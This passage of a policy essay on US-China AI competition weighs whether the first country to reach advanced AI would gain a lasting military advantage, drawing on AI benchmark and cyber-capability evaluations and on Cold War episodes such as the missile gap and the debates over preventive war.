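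The plan depends on countermeasures being good enough. If AGI produced a real wonder weapon, American preparations might fail almost immediately. Frelinger and Mueller recommend keeping as many options open as possible, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that any of them would work. Defending against the most advanced AI may also require AI that is nearly as good, so even a country that has given up on winning the race would need to avoid falling far behind. For the first few years, its budget could be similar to that of a country still trying to win.

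Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base on each side remaining vulnerable to sabotage. If the United States protected its data centers so well that China could not disrupt them, Chinese leaders might suspect that Washington was preparing to race for superintelligence. Soviet planners similarly saw American missile defenses as cover for a first strike. Beijing would more readily accept Frelinger and Mueller's approach if China protected its own projects in the same way, but then the United States would have to give up much of its ability to stop those projects.

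## Would the first country to reach advanced AI win a lasting military advantage?

Probably not, although cyber operations could be an exception. The belief that the first country to reach advanced AI will stay ahead militarily combines four claims, and the most alarming descriptions of a Chinese breakthrough depend on all of them:

1. One country gets there clearly before the other.
2. Its lead lasts.
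3. It quickly turns the lead into military power.
4. The other country cannot respond.

Suppose each of the four claims has a 70 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then only about 24 percent. Nobody knows the real chances, but an official who is fairly confident of each claim can easily be too confident of the conclusion.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

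By most measurements, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to nine months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

A lag of eight months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI scores models much as exams score students, estimating the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

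CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model comes out about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills. The gap varies widely by field:

| CAISI test | GPT-5.5 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking problems | 71% | 32% (estimate) | 39% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
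| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | Not reported |
| Science olympiad problems | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| High school competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 99% |

The Chinese models nearly match GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, partly because those tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The Chinese models are much weaker at hacking and software, which matter more to a military.

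The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. Those DeepSeek selected implied a lag of only two months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, covers models that anyone can download, a group that includes most leading Chinese models. It puts them eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide.

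Researchers disagree about whether the gap between US and Chinese AI is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI sees it widening, while the testing company Artificial Analysis finds it fairly steady. The article warns that CAISI, as a US agency, may have a political agenda. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed to between four and seven. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier of its index in that time has been American.

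Some reports of near parity rely on a weaker measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent because a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on one benchmark and an Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A difference in scores is weak evidence of how long the gap would take to close, or of whether the remaining tasks are the ones that matter.

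Opinions about the US lead in AI can also change within weeks. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

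By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). In October its successor reached fourth, three points behind the best American model, according to the Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (박, 2026). A month later, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

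A short lag makes a lead hard to keep, and six months is little time to use one, since the Pentagon took two years to field a few hundred Replicator drones. But a short lag also makes surprise easier, because a country that is only months behind can take the lead with one unexpectedly good model, perhaps in secret.

### Could AI that does AI research make a lead last?

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. The country with the better AI would improve it faster, and its rival would fall further behind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting of officials and researchers where speakers raised this possibility. One speaker defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation". Participants also thought early adopters might gain advantages that build on each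 other.

Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one when it builds an AI that doubles the speed of its research. By the time the Chinese laboratory builds the same AI six months later, the American laboratory has made progress that would once have taken a year. The Chinese laboratory now works at double speed too, so it needs six months to make the same progress. It is still six months behind, but the difference between the two laboratories' models has doubled.

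This may already be happening. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind. He thought the gap had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now", meaning each one contains more progress. A lag of the same length could therefore become more dangerous.

However, a six-month lead would grow into several years only if the follower improved more slowly than the leader had from the same stage. Having fewer chips could slow the follower in this way. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that China's main constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory. China's larger electricity supply, which worried the Special Competitive Studies Project, cannot replace missing chips. If Qian is right, accelerating research would help the United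 States more, and China would have trouble keeping a lead even if it got one.

A follower can also copy the leader through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The Korea Times reported that on September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from American models. A company could prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, although spies might still steal the model.

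Chinese developers say their models speed up their research too, The Decoder noted. They also tend to release models sooner, which could "massively favor" them if self-improvement turns out to need data from users, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. So AI research by AI might widen the American lead, but it could also help China catch up. We don't yet have enough evidence to know which effect will be larger.

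### From a better model to a stronger military

A country with a lasting lead in AI models would still have to turn that lead into military power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mostly by spreading it through their economies, and that inventing it matters less. In the late nineteenth century, German companies led the world in chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers, used new machinery in more industries, and became the stronger economic power.

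In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) cites Ding's comparison of AI to a sprint followed by a marathon. The sprint is the race to build an advanced AI, and the marathon is the long work of using it. Jackson adds that accidents and misuse will slow countries down. Suppose one country adopts AI a year before its rival and gains 10 units of benefit a year, but loses 4 of them to accidents. The rival also gains 10 a year but loses only 1. The rival catches up two years after it adopts AI, then moves ahead.

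The numbers in that example are invented, and Jackson's own scenarios are hypothetical. His argument also works only if nobody uses the head start to end the competition early, and people who fear a wonder weapon expect someone to do that. But the argument is a good reason to doubt that reaching AGI first would decide an ordinary contest between two large economies.

Ding's argument may not favor the United States. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that China's "AI Plus" policy concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries, while American companies emphasize breakthroughs. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it.

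Armed forces usually take longer than companies to absorb a technology, because they have to change their training, tactics and chains of command. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but more than 20 years later the Japanese and American navies used carriers to dominate the Pacific. AI adds a problem of trust, because soldiers may ignore good advice from a machine or follow bad advice. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that either habit could keep the US military from benefiting fully from AI.

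AI may also help the country with more equipment, regardless of which country has the better model. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) consider four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against defense. They advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", in which junior officers decide how to carry out an order.

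In one of the report's scenarios, 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones, according to ScienceBlog. The calculation uses a model from the First World War era. In its best-known version, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. By that formula, 100 drones would each have to be about 90 times as good to match 950. The formula assumes that every drone can reach and attack any enemy drone, which is rarely true in war. Still, it suggests that China could use its enormous drone industry to make up for somewhat weaker AI, which would reduce the military value of an American lead in AI models.

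### Cyber operations are the hardest case

Cyber operations fit the belief best, because attackers can use a new model as soon as it works, without building factories or retraining an army. Progress has also come in jumps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 46 percent of CAISI's hacking problems. By the start of May, CAISI had tested GPT-5.5, which solved 71 percent. In September, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its models had reached before. That level is for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict sales.

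The most useful comparison with China comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the Chinese model's release. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

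The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

These results contradict the claim that China had erased the American lead, at least in hacking. But GLM-5.2, only a month older, had reached step 11, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The tests therefore show that Kimi K3 can break into small, poorly protected networks, but not that any model, American or Chinese, could disable a country.

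Later evidence is mixed. In October, a DeepSeek model came second in Artificial Analysis's ranking of cyber skills, according to the Korean report. CAISI switches off the American models' safeguards before testing them, but if Artificial Analysis tested public versions that refuse some hacking requests, its ranking would overstate DeepSeek's skills relative to the American models'. Moonshot deliberately limited its next model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, and outsiders would need to test the claim, but a company trying to build a cyberweapon in public would be unlikely to advertise such a limit.

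Better hacking also has to produce a military result. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), another RAND paper, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely decided anything important: attackers could not predict the effects of an operation, secrecy rules got in their way, and they never had enough experts. Sulmeyer thinks AI will mostly solve the shortage of experts. That could allow many more attacks at once, but a president who wanted to disarm an enemy would still need to know beforehand that the attack would work.

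A country that was attacked would probably still be able to retaliate. China today has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and a cyberattack that left them usable would not keep it from striking back. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a clearer lead than anyone is likely to have in AI, but this did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

### Is it an "arms race"?

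Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, rejected the phrase "AI arms race", as General Shanahan did. She argued in 2019 that AI is a group of techniques with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon. She also argued that the phrase narrows the discussion to who is winning and encourages the hostility it is meant to describe.

Paul Scharre of CNAS objected on different grounds in 2021, arguing that military competition in AI was dangerous but was not an arms race. Scholars usually define an arms race as two rivals increasing their military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Military spending on AI did not come close to that. By one estimate, it was less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. But Scharre worried that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to field unsafe systems, and that automated weapons might speed up combat until people lost control of it.

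Supporters of the "arms race" label can reply that military budgets now leave out most of the spending, because private companies pay to develop the models that the military uses. They can also reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare* (Morgan and Cohen, RAND, 2020) argued that the United States had to develop AI because China and Russia were pursuing it so aggressively. In 2016, the historian Edward Geist had used the label to argue for restraint, writing that it was too late to stop the race and that governments should try to manage it.

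The first reply answers Scharre's definition well, but it supports Roff's point, because most of that private money pays for products such as coding assistants and search tools. The label does the most harm by suggesting that somebody will win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, officials can cite China as a reason to go faster no matter how far ahead the United States is.

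### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s, US officials twice wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in the most important weapons of the day.

The first scare was about bombers. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Western observers saw more of the new Soviet long-range bombers than they had expected, reportedly because the Soviets flew the same aircraft past more than once. In 1956, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960. It had fewer than 200 that year, far fewer than the United States. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956 and did not find the expected fleet.

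In October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged fears of this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the real number was apparently four.

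The analysts had little direct evidence from inside a closed country, so they estimated what Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would build it. The Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles of its own, produced the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Politicians also took up the issue, including John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

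The main result was a larger American arsenal. Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget in 1956, more than President Eisenhower had asked for. In February 1961, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, but the administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, now far behind, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference. The false alarm contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, though it did not lead to a preventive attack.

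Qian finds similar mistakes in American views of Chinese AI, which treat China's ambitions as achievements, its resources as usable capabilities, and a few examples as the whole picture. In the 1950s, the equivalents were Khrushchev's boasts, factory capacity and the air show. The main difference is that Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so testers can measure them directly. American officials now have much better evidence than Eisenhower had in 1955, although it covers only the models that China chooses to release.

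### The Soviet bomb of 1949

US intelligence had made the opposite mistake a few years earlier. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought that the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953 and could do so in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion days later, but on September 20 the CIA issued an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

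American officials had underestimated how much the Soviets had learned from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. They had also expected the Soviets to have more trouble finding uranium. A rival that copies can catch up much faster than one that has to discover everything itself, and this also applies to Chinese companies that distill American models. The analysts whom Kimi K3 surprised in July 2026 were wrong by about six months, compared with almost four years for the CIA.

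Always assuming the worst does not protect officials from both underestimating and overestimating a rival. It would have helped them predict the date of the Soviet bomb more accurately, but it also led them to believe in bomber and missile gaps that did not exist. When the Soviet test surprised the United States in 1949, the country still had time to respond. It had well over 100 atomic bombs, and the Soviets needed years to build a force that could reach American cities. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and rejected calls for a preventive war.

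## Do military organizations favor striking first?

Some of the calls for preventive war that Truman rejected came from his own generals. Political scientists have a theory that would explain this. It holds that armed forces prefer to attack because attacking suits them as organizations, and that officers' training makes a war now look better than a war later. The American record supports part of the theory. For almost a decade after 1945, senior Air Force officers argued for striking the Soviet Union. But some civilians agreed with them, and when the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963, the pressure to do so came mainly from President Kennedy and his advisers.

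### Why armed forces prefer offensive plans

The American scholars Jack Snyder, Stephen Van Evera and Barry Posen published the main versions of the theory in 1984. Snyder and Van Evera wanted to explain the First World War. Snyder (1984) argued in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* that by 1914, trenches and accurate rifle fire had given defenders a large advantage, which should have made Europe very stable. Instead, the European armies planned to attack, so every government feared invasion.

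*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) collected the arguments that officers made for this faith in attack. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to have mathematical proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that the defenders are in trenches while the attackers cross open ground.

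Military professionals may favor attacking partly because it gives them control. An attacking army chooses the time and place and follows a plan it has rehearsed, while a defending army has to react. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen treated this wish to reduce uncertainty as a main source of offensive plans. According to the Niskanen Center, his later work included intervention by civilian officials among the uncertainties that armies try to manage. On August 1, 1914, Germany's war plan kept the Kaiser from making a political choice. He asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole German army east and leave France alone, and Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

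Military organizations also favor offense because it usually requires a larger army and budget, and because victories bring more prestige than a successful defense. Snyder argued in *The Ideology of the Offensive* that the pursuit of autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth often outweighs rational calculation.

Posen's own cases show the limits of this explanation. He studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and found that the French army chose a defensive doctrine. In Britain, the Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but civilian ministers pushed it to build the fighters that later won the Battle of Britain. Posen concluded that civilians tend to step in when foreign threats grow, and that they can change what a military wants.

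Offensive plans can also help cause a war that their planners did not intend. In late July 1914, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Ministers who believed this had almost no time to find out what Germany was doing. Van Evera thought that if European leaders had understood how strong the defense was, the crisis would probably have stayed a minor quarrel between Austria and Serbia. Officials who believed that AI gives a decisive advantage to whoever attacks first would feel the same pressure to hurry, even if they were wrong.

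### From offensive plans to preventive war

An officer may want an offensive plan and still hope never to use it. In a 1994 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan made the stronger claim that officers are more likely than civilians to favor preventive war. He later revised the article for *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, who believed that even a few nuclear weapons would deter any rational attacker.

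Sagan began by arguing that people who think war is likely are more inclined to become officers, and that years of preparing for war strengthen this belief. An officer who is sure that war is coming only has to decide when to fight, and will prefer a time when the enemy is weak. Preventive war also suits military organizations' preference for control, because the attacker can carry out its standard plan on the day it chooses.

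Planning for the worst case makes an enemy look stronger and the time to act look shorter. Commanders have reason to plan this way, because underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating it usually just means spending too much. In December 1960, US intelligence agencies thought China would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1963. Two months later, Air Force planners told their chief of staff that a test might come in late 1961. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, cites this as an example of the Air Force's tendency to exaggerate. China tested its bomb in October 1964, so a president who had accepted the Air Force's date would have thought he had less than a year to act when he had more than three.

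The last mechanism is that officers pay little attention to what follows victory. They learn to define victory as the defeat of enemy forces, and they plan for the next operation. They leave running the conquered country, calming allies and answering to voters to politicians. A preventive war looks much less burdensome to a planner who doesn't consider what happens after the enemy surrenders.

Van Evera (2001) later came to a different view of what officers want. In the chapter *Militarism*, he called armed forces "both unwarlike and war-causing". He argued that they have no natural wish for war, which can ruin an army, but that they need civilians to pay for them. They therefore exaggerate the hostility of other countries, the benefits of moving first and the ease of conquest. Civilians may believe these claims and decide to fight. Officers may also come to believe their own claims, which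 Van Evera called "blowback".

Van Evera's version of the theory fits today's debate about Chinese AI better than Sagan's. Serving US officers have publicly asked for drones, faster targeting and less bureaucracy, and none has asked for an attack. On Van Evera's account, that is only partly reassuring, because a president could hear years of their warnings and draw a more violent conclusion than they intended.

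### The Air Force and the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The early Cold War is the best American test of Sagan's theory because the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union at first had none. In September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a secret report that the country could not let an enemy strike first out of a "misguided and perilous idea of avoiding an aggressive attitude". They wanted to act once an enemy was visibly gathering its forces. An attack might then be days or years away, so the policy could cover both preemptive and preventive war.

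Gentile, a historian of air power, found that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. This makes the records hard to interpret. A planner who wrote about "anticipating" an attack might have meant preventive war and avoided the phrase, or he might have meant exactly what he wrote.

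In April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet atomic test, civilian officials led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, drafted NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that called for massive rearmament but rejected preventive war. The paper argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take over most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, and that US allies would too, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterward. The paper did allow preemption, meaning a strike in response to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered".

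The first reason came partly from the military itself. In May 1949, a committee under an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon, had reported to the Joint Chiefs that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union. So although officers made many of the arguments for a preventive war, they also supplied some of the best evidence against it.

The argument became public that summer, during the Korean War. On August 25, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, a civilian lawyer, said in a speech in Boston that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later, Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, told an Alabama newspaper that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to.

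The Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, suspended Anderson on September 1. That evening Truman said in a national broadcast, "We do not believe in aggression or preventive war." Yet Sagan lists Vandenberg and Curtis LeMay, later famous as the head of the US bomber force, among six senior generals who privately expressed sympathy for preventive war. Anderson seems to have been suspended for speaking to a reporter. Matthews, who had said much the same thing a week earlier, stayed in office for most of another year.

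Private discussion continued after Truman's statement ended the public debate. General Nathan Twining, who had succeeded Vandenberg, sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis" in August 1953, the month the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. He warned that the survival of the United States would soon depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". Before then, he wrote, the country might have to make decisions that could lead to general war.

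The Air War College was working on a more detailed plan, Project Control. The United States would take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe, dissolved its organization of foreign communist parties and ended its alliance with China. If the threats failed, the planners supported preventive war. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was enthusiastic when he heard the plan in July 1954. State Department officials complained that it was just another version of preventive war.

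In mid-1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs also briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to bring about war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. That November, Radford told the National Security Council that the chiefs could "guarantee" a good result only if the war came before the Soviets reached "atomic plenty". He acknowledged that US policy prohibited preventive war.

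Not all officers agreed. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected in 1954 that deliberately starting a war would violate the country's founding principles. An officer's service may have predicted his opinion better than his being in the military did. The split between the services fits the part of the theory about resources. The Air Force would have carried out the attack and had already gained the most from plans for atomic war, while the Army was losing troops and money under Eisenhower's budgets.

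Eisenhower took the argument for preventive war more seriously than his later reputation suggests. In September 1953, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that a permanent arms race might force them to ask whether they had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), used this and similar documents to show that both civilian and military leaders worried about losing the US nuclear advantage. He also found that the changing balance affected decisions short of preventive war. American leaders avoided escalation in late 1950, when they felt unready for a general war, and were more willing to risk escalation by 1953, after rearming.

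In 1954, Eisenhower decided against preventive war, and in August he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. According to Sagan, he objected because he doubted that war was inevitable, not on moral grounds. He thought nuclear deterrence would hold and hoped the Soviet system would eventually fall from within. In June he had also asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe River in Germany to Vladivostok in ruins, without government or communications.

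Sagan's theory predicts that officers will neglect this question, but Eisenhower had been an officer for most of his life. He had also governed the American zone of occupied Germany in 1945, so he knew what victory could require. His example suggests that having run a defeated country matters at least as much as being a civilian.

Senior officers repeatedly supported preventive war in these years, and continued to do so for years after their civilian superiors had ruled it out. The record does not show that the United States nearly attacked, and Sagan does not claim that it did, though he thinks the narrow military argument might have won without the two presidents' broader objections.

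### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

The debate about China's nuclear program is a closer parallel to the one about Chinese AI. The United States was well ahead, China was secretive, and American officials feared what China would do with a technology it did not yet have. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s.

Sagan uses this case as further evidence that officers favor preventive war and civilians resist it. He quotes the Joint Chiefs' warning that a Chinese bomb would have "a marked impact" on American security. The Chiefs thought a conventional strike on the nuclear sites was feasible but also recommended considering a nuclear one.

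Documents released after Sagan first published his argument support a different account. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, led the search for ways to stop China. The "marked impact" warning came from a June 1961 report in which the chiefs did not specify the military effects, so it is weak evidence that they wanted a war.

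William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, later recalled that Kennedy liked to "think out loud" about sending an anonymous airplane to destroy the Chinese facilities, of which there were "only" a couple. Foster himself once raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Burr and Richelson show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks, although Bundy claimed in 1988 that there had been only talk and no serious planning.

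The Joint Chiefs studied the problem at the request of a civilian, Nitze, who was by then an assistant secretary of defense. In early 1963 he asked how the United States could "persuade or compel" China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. On April 29 the chiefs replied with measures ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. They thought the best approach was to work with Moscow and warned that there was "no guarantee" that open force or any other method would succeed. LeMay, one of the generals on Sagan's list, signed the covering letter as acting chairman.

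Kennedy approached Moscow first. In July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about China's nuclear program, but Khrushchev did not answer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. In September, Bundy met Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader and head of its intelligence services. Bundy had no interest in supporting an invasion of the mainland, but the two men agreed to discuss ways to delay China's nuclear program. American officials began to consider a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

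The military was more involved by November, when General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained in a memorandum that nobody had written about how to prevent or delay a Chinese bomb, though the chiefs had done so in April. He wanted a study of covert action. The memorandum shows how a military staff can take up a president's idea and push it further.

The most effective opposition came from Robert Johnson, a member of the State Department's policy planning staff. In October 1963, he finished a study concluding that a few bombs would let China do very little that it could not do already. The United States could destroy China, and a small Chinese arsenal would not change that "basic asymmetry", as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He thought Chinese leaders would probably stay cautious, and their bomb would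 be most useful for deterring an attack on China. He expected border conflicts and support for revolutionaries to remain the main problems, so existing policies "require no change".

In 1964, Johnson considered the case for attacking China's nuclear program. He accepted that destroying it would give India and perhaps Japan less reason to build bombs of their own. But the United States could not be sure of hitting every facility, and China could rebuild whatever it lost. An unprovoked attack would also do severe political damage that would last for years.

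President Lyndon Johnson received a summary of this work that spring. On September 15, with a Chinese test apparently close, he met with Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA Director John McCone. His advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but still hoped to act jointly with Moscow. Bundy's record lists no military officer at the meeting. Burr and Richelson add that Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. The Soviets remained unresponsive, and China tested its bomb on October 16.

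Robert Johnson's forecast has held up well. China kept a small arsenal for decades and did not become noticeably more reckless toward the United States after its nuclear test. India did test a nuclear device in 1974, so he had identified a real benefit, but delaying India's test would hardly have justified a war with China.

### Are officers keener on war than civilians?

The evidence suggests that American officers are generally no more eager than civilians to go to war. Richard Betts examined US decisions about using force between 1945 and 1972 in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) and found that senior officers were often no keener to intervene than civilian officials, though they usually wanted to use more force once a war had begun. Van Evera accepts that finding and thinks US military advice has become more cautious, relative to civilian opinion, since 1972. He also cites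 generals in Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and Finland who tried to hold back more aggressive politicians. Sagan replies that preventive war is a special case. Truman's military and civilian advisers agreed in November 1950 not to use the atomic bomb in Korea, but they disagreed about striking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. Sagan's distinction explains the early 1950s well, but not 1963, when civilians led the search for a way to attack.

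The current debate also looks more like 1963 than 1954, when the president restrained his officers. In 1963 a president wanted action, and the restraint came from a State Department analyst, an uncooperative Soviet government and, a year later, an approaching election. Today Hegseth and Michael, both civilian appointees, describe AI as a race that the United States must win, while Shanahan, a retired general, is one of the clearest critics of such language. Civilian control gives the decision to elected leaders and their appointees, but it doesn't ensure that they will be cautious.

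Robert Johnson's part in this depended on his having time to write and on senior officials being willing to read a study that contradicted the president's view. Rusk received the study favorably. The Pentagon has dismantled advisory boards on the grounds that they stifled innovation, so it may now have fewer people who could write such a study, although the State Department and the intelligence agencies could still produce one.

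### Why a software project is different

China's nuclear program was a much easier target than an AI project would be. It depended on a few large plants, which American aircraft and satellites photographed. Even so, US analysts misunderstood what they saw. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, and in April 1962 the CIA had not yet realized that a plant at Lanzhou was designed to enrich uranium. An attack aimed at plutonium production might have missed the plant that mattered most, and aerial photographs reveal even less about a data center.

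A nuclear test is also hard to hide and fairly easy to interpret. It shakes the ground and releases radioactive particles, and afterward everyone agrees that the country has a bomb. AGI could arrive without such an event. Worst-case planning would then have more influence over estimates of when it arrives, because no test would prove the planners wrong.

The risk of retaliation is also much greater now than it was in 1963, when China had no nuclear weapons and could not hit American cities. Even at that lower risk, Kennedy and Johnson decided against attacking alone.

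Organizational interests also give the military less reason to strike first this time. In 1950 the Air Force had the bombers for a preventive war and stood to gain money and prestige from that mission. No branch of today's armed forces depends on plans to bomb data centers. The services gain more from buying AI, so the theory predicts that they will cite the Chinese threat to ask for more of it, as they have done.

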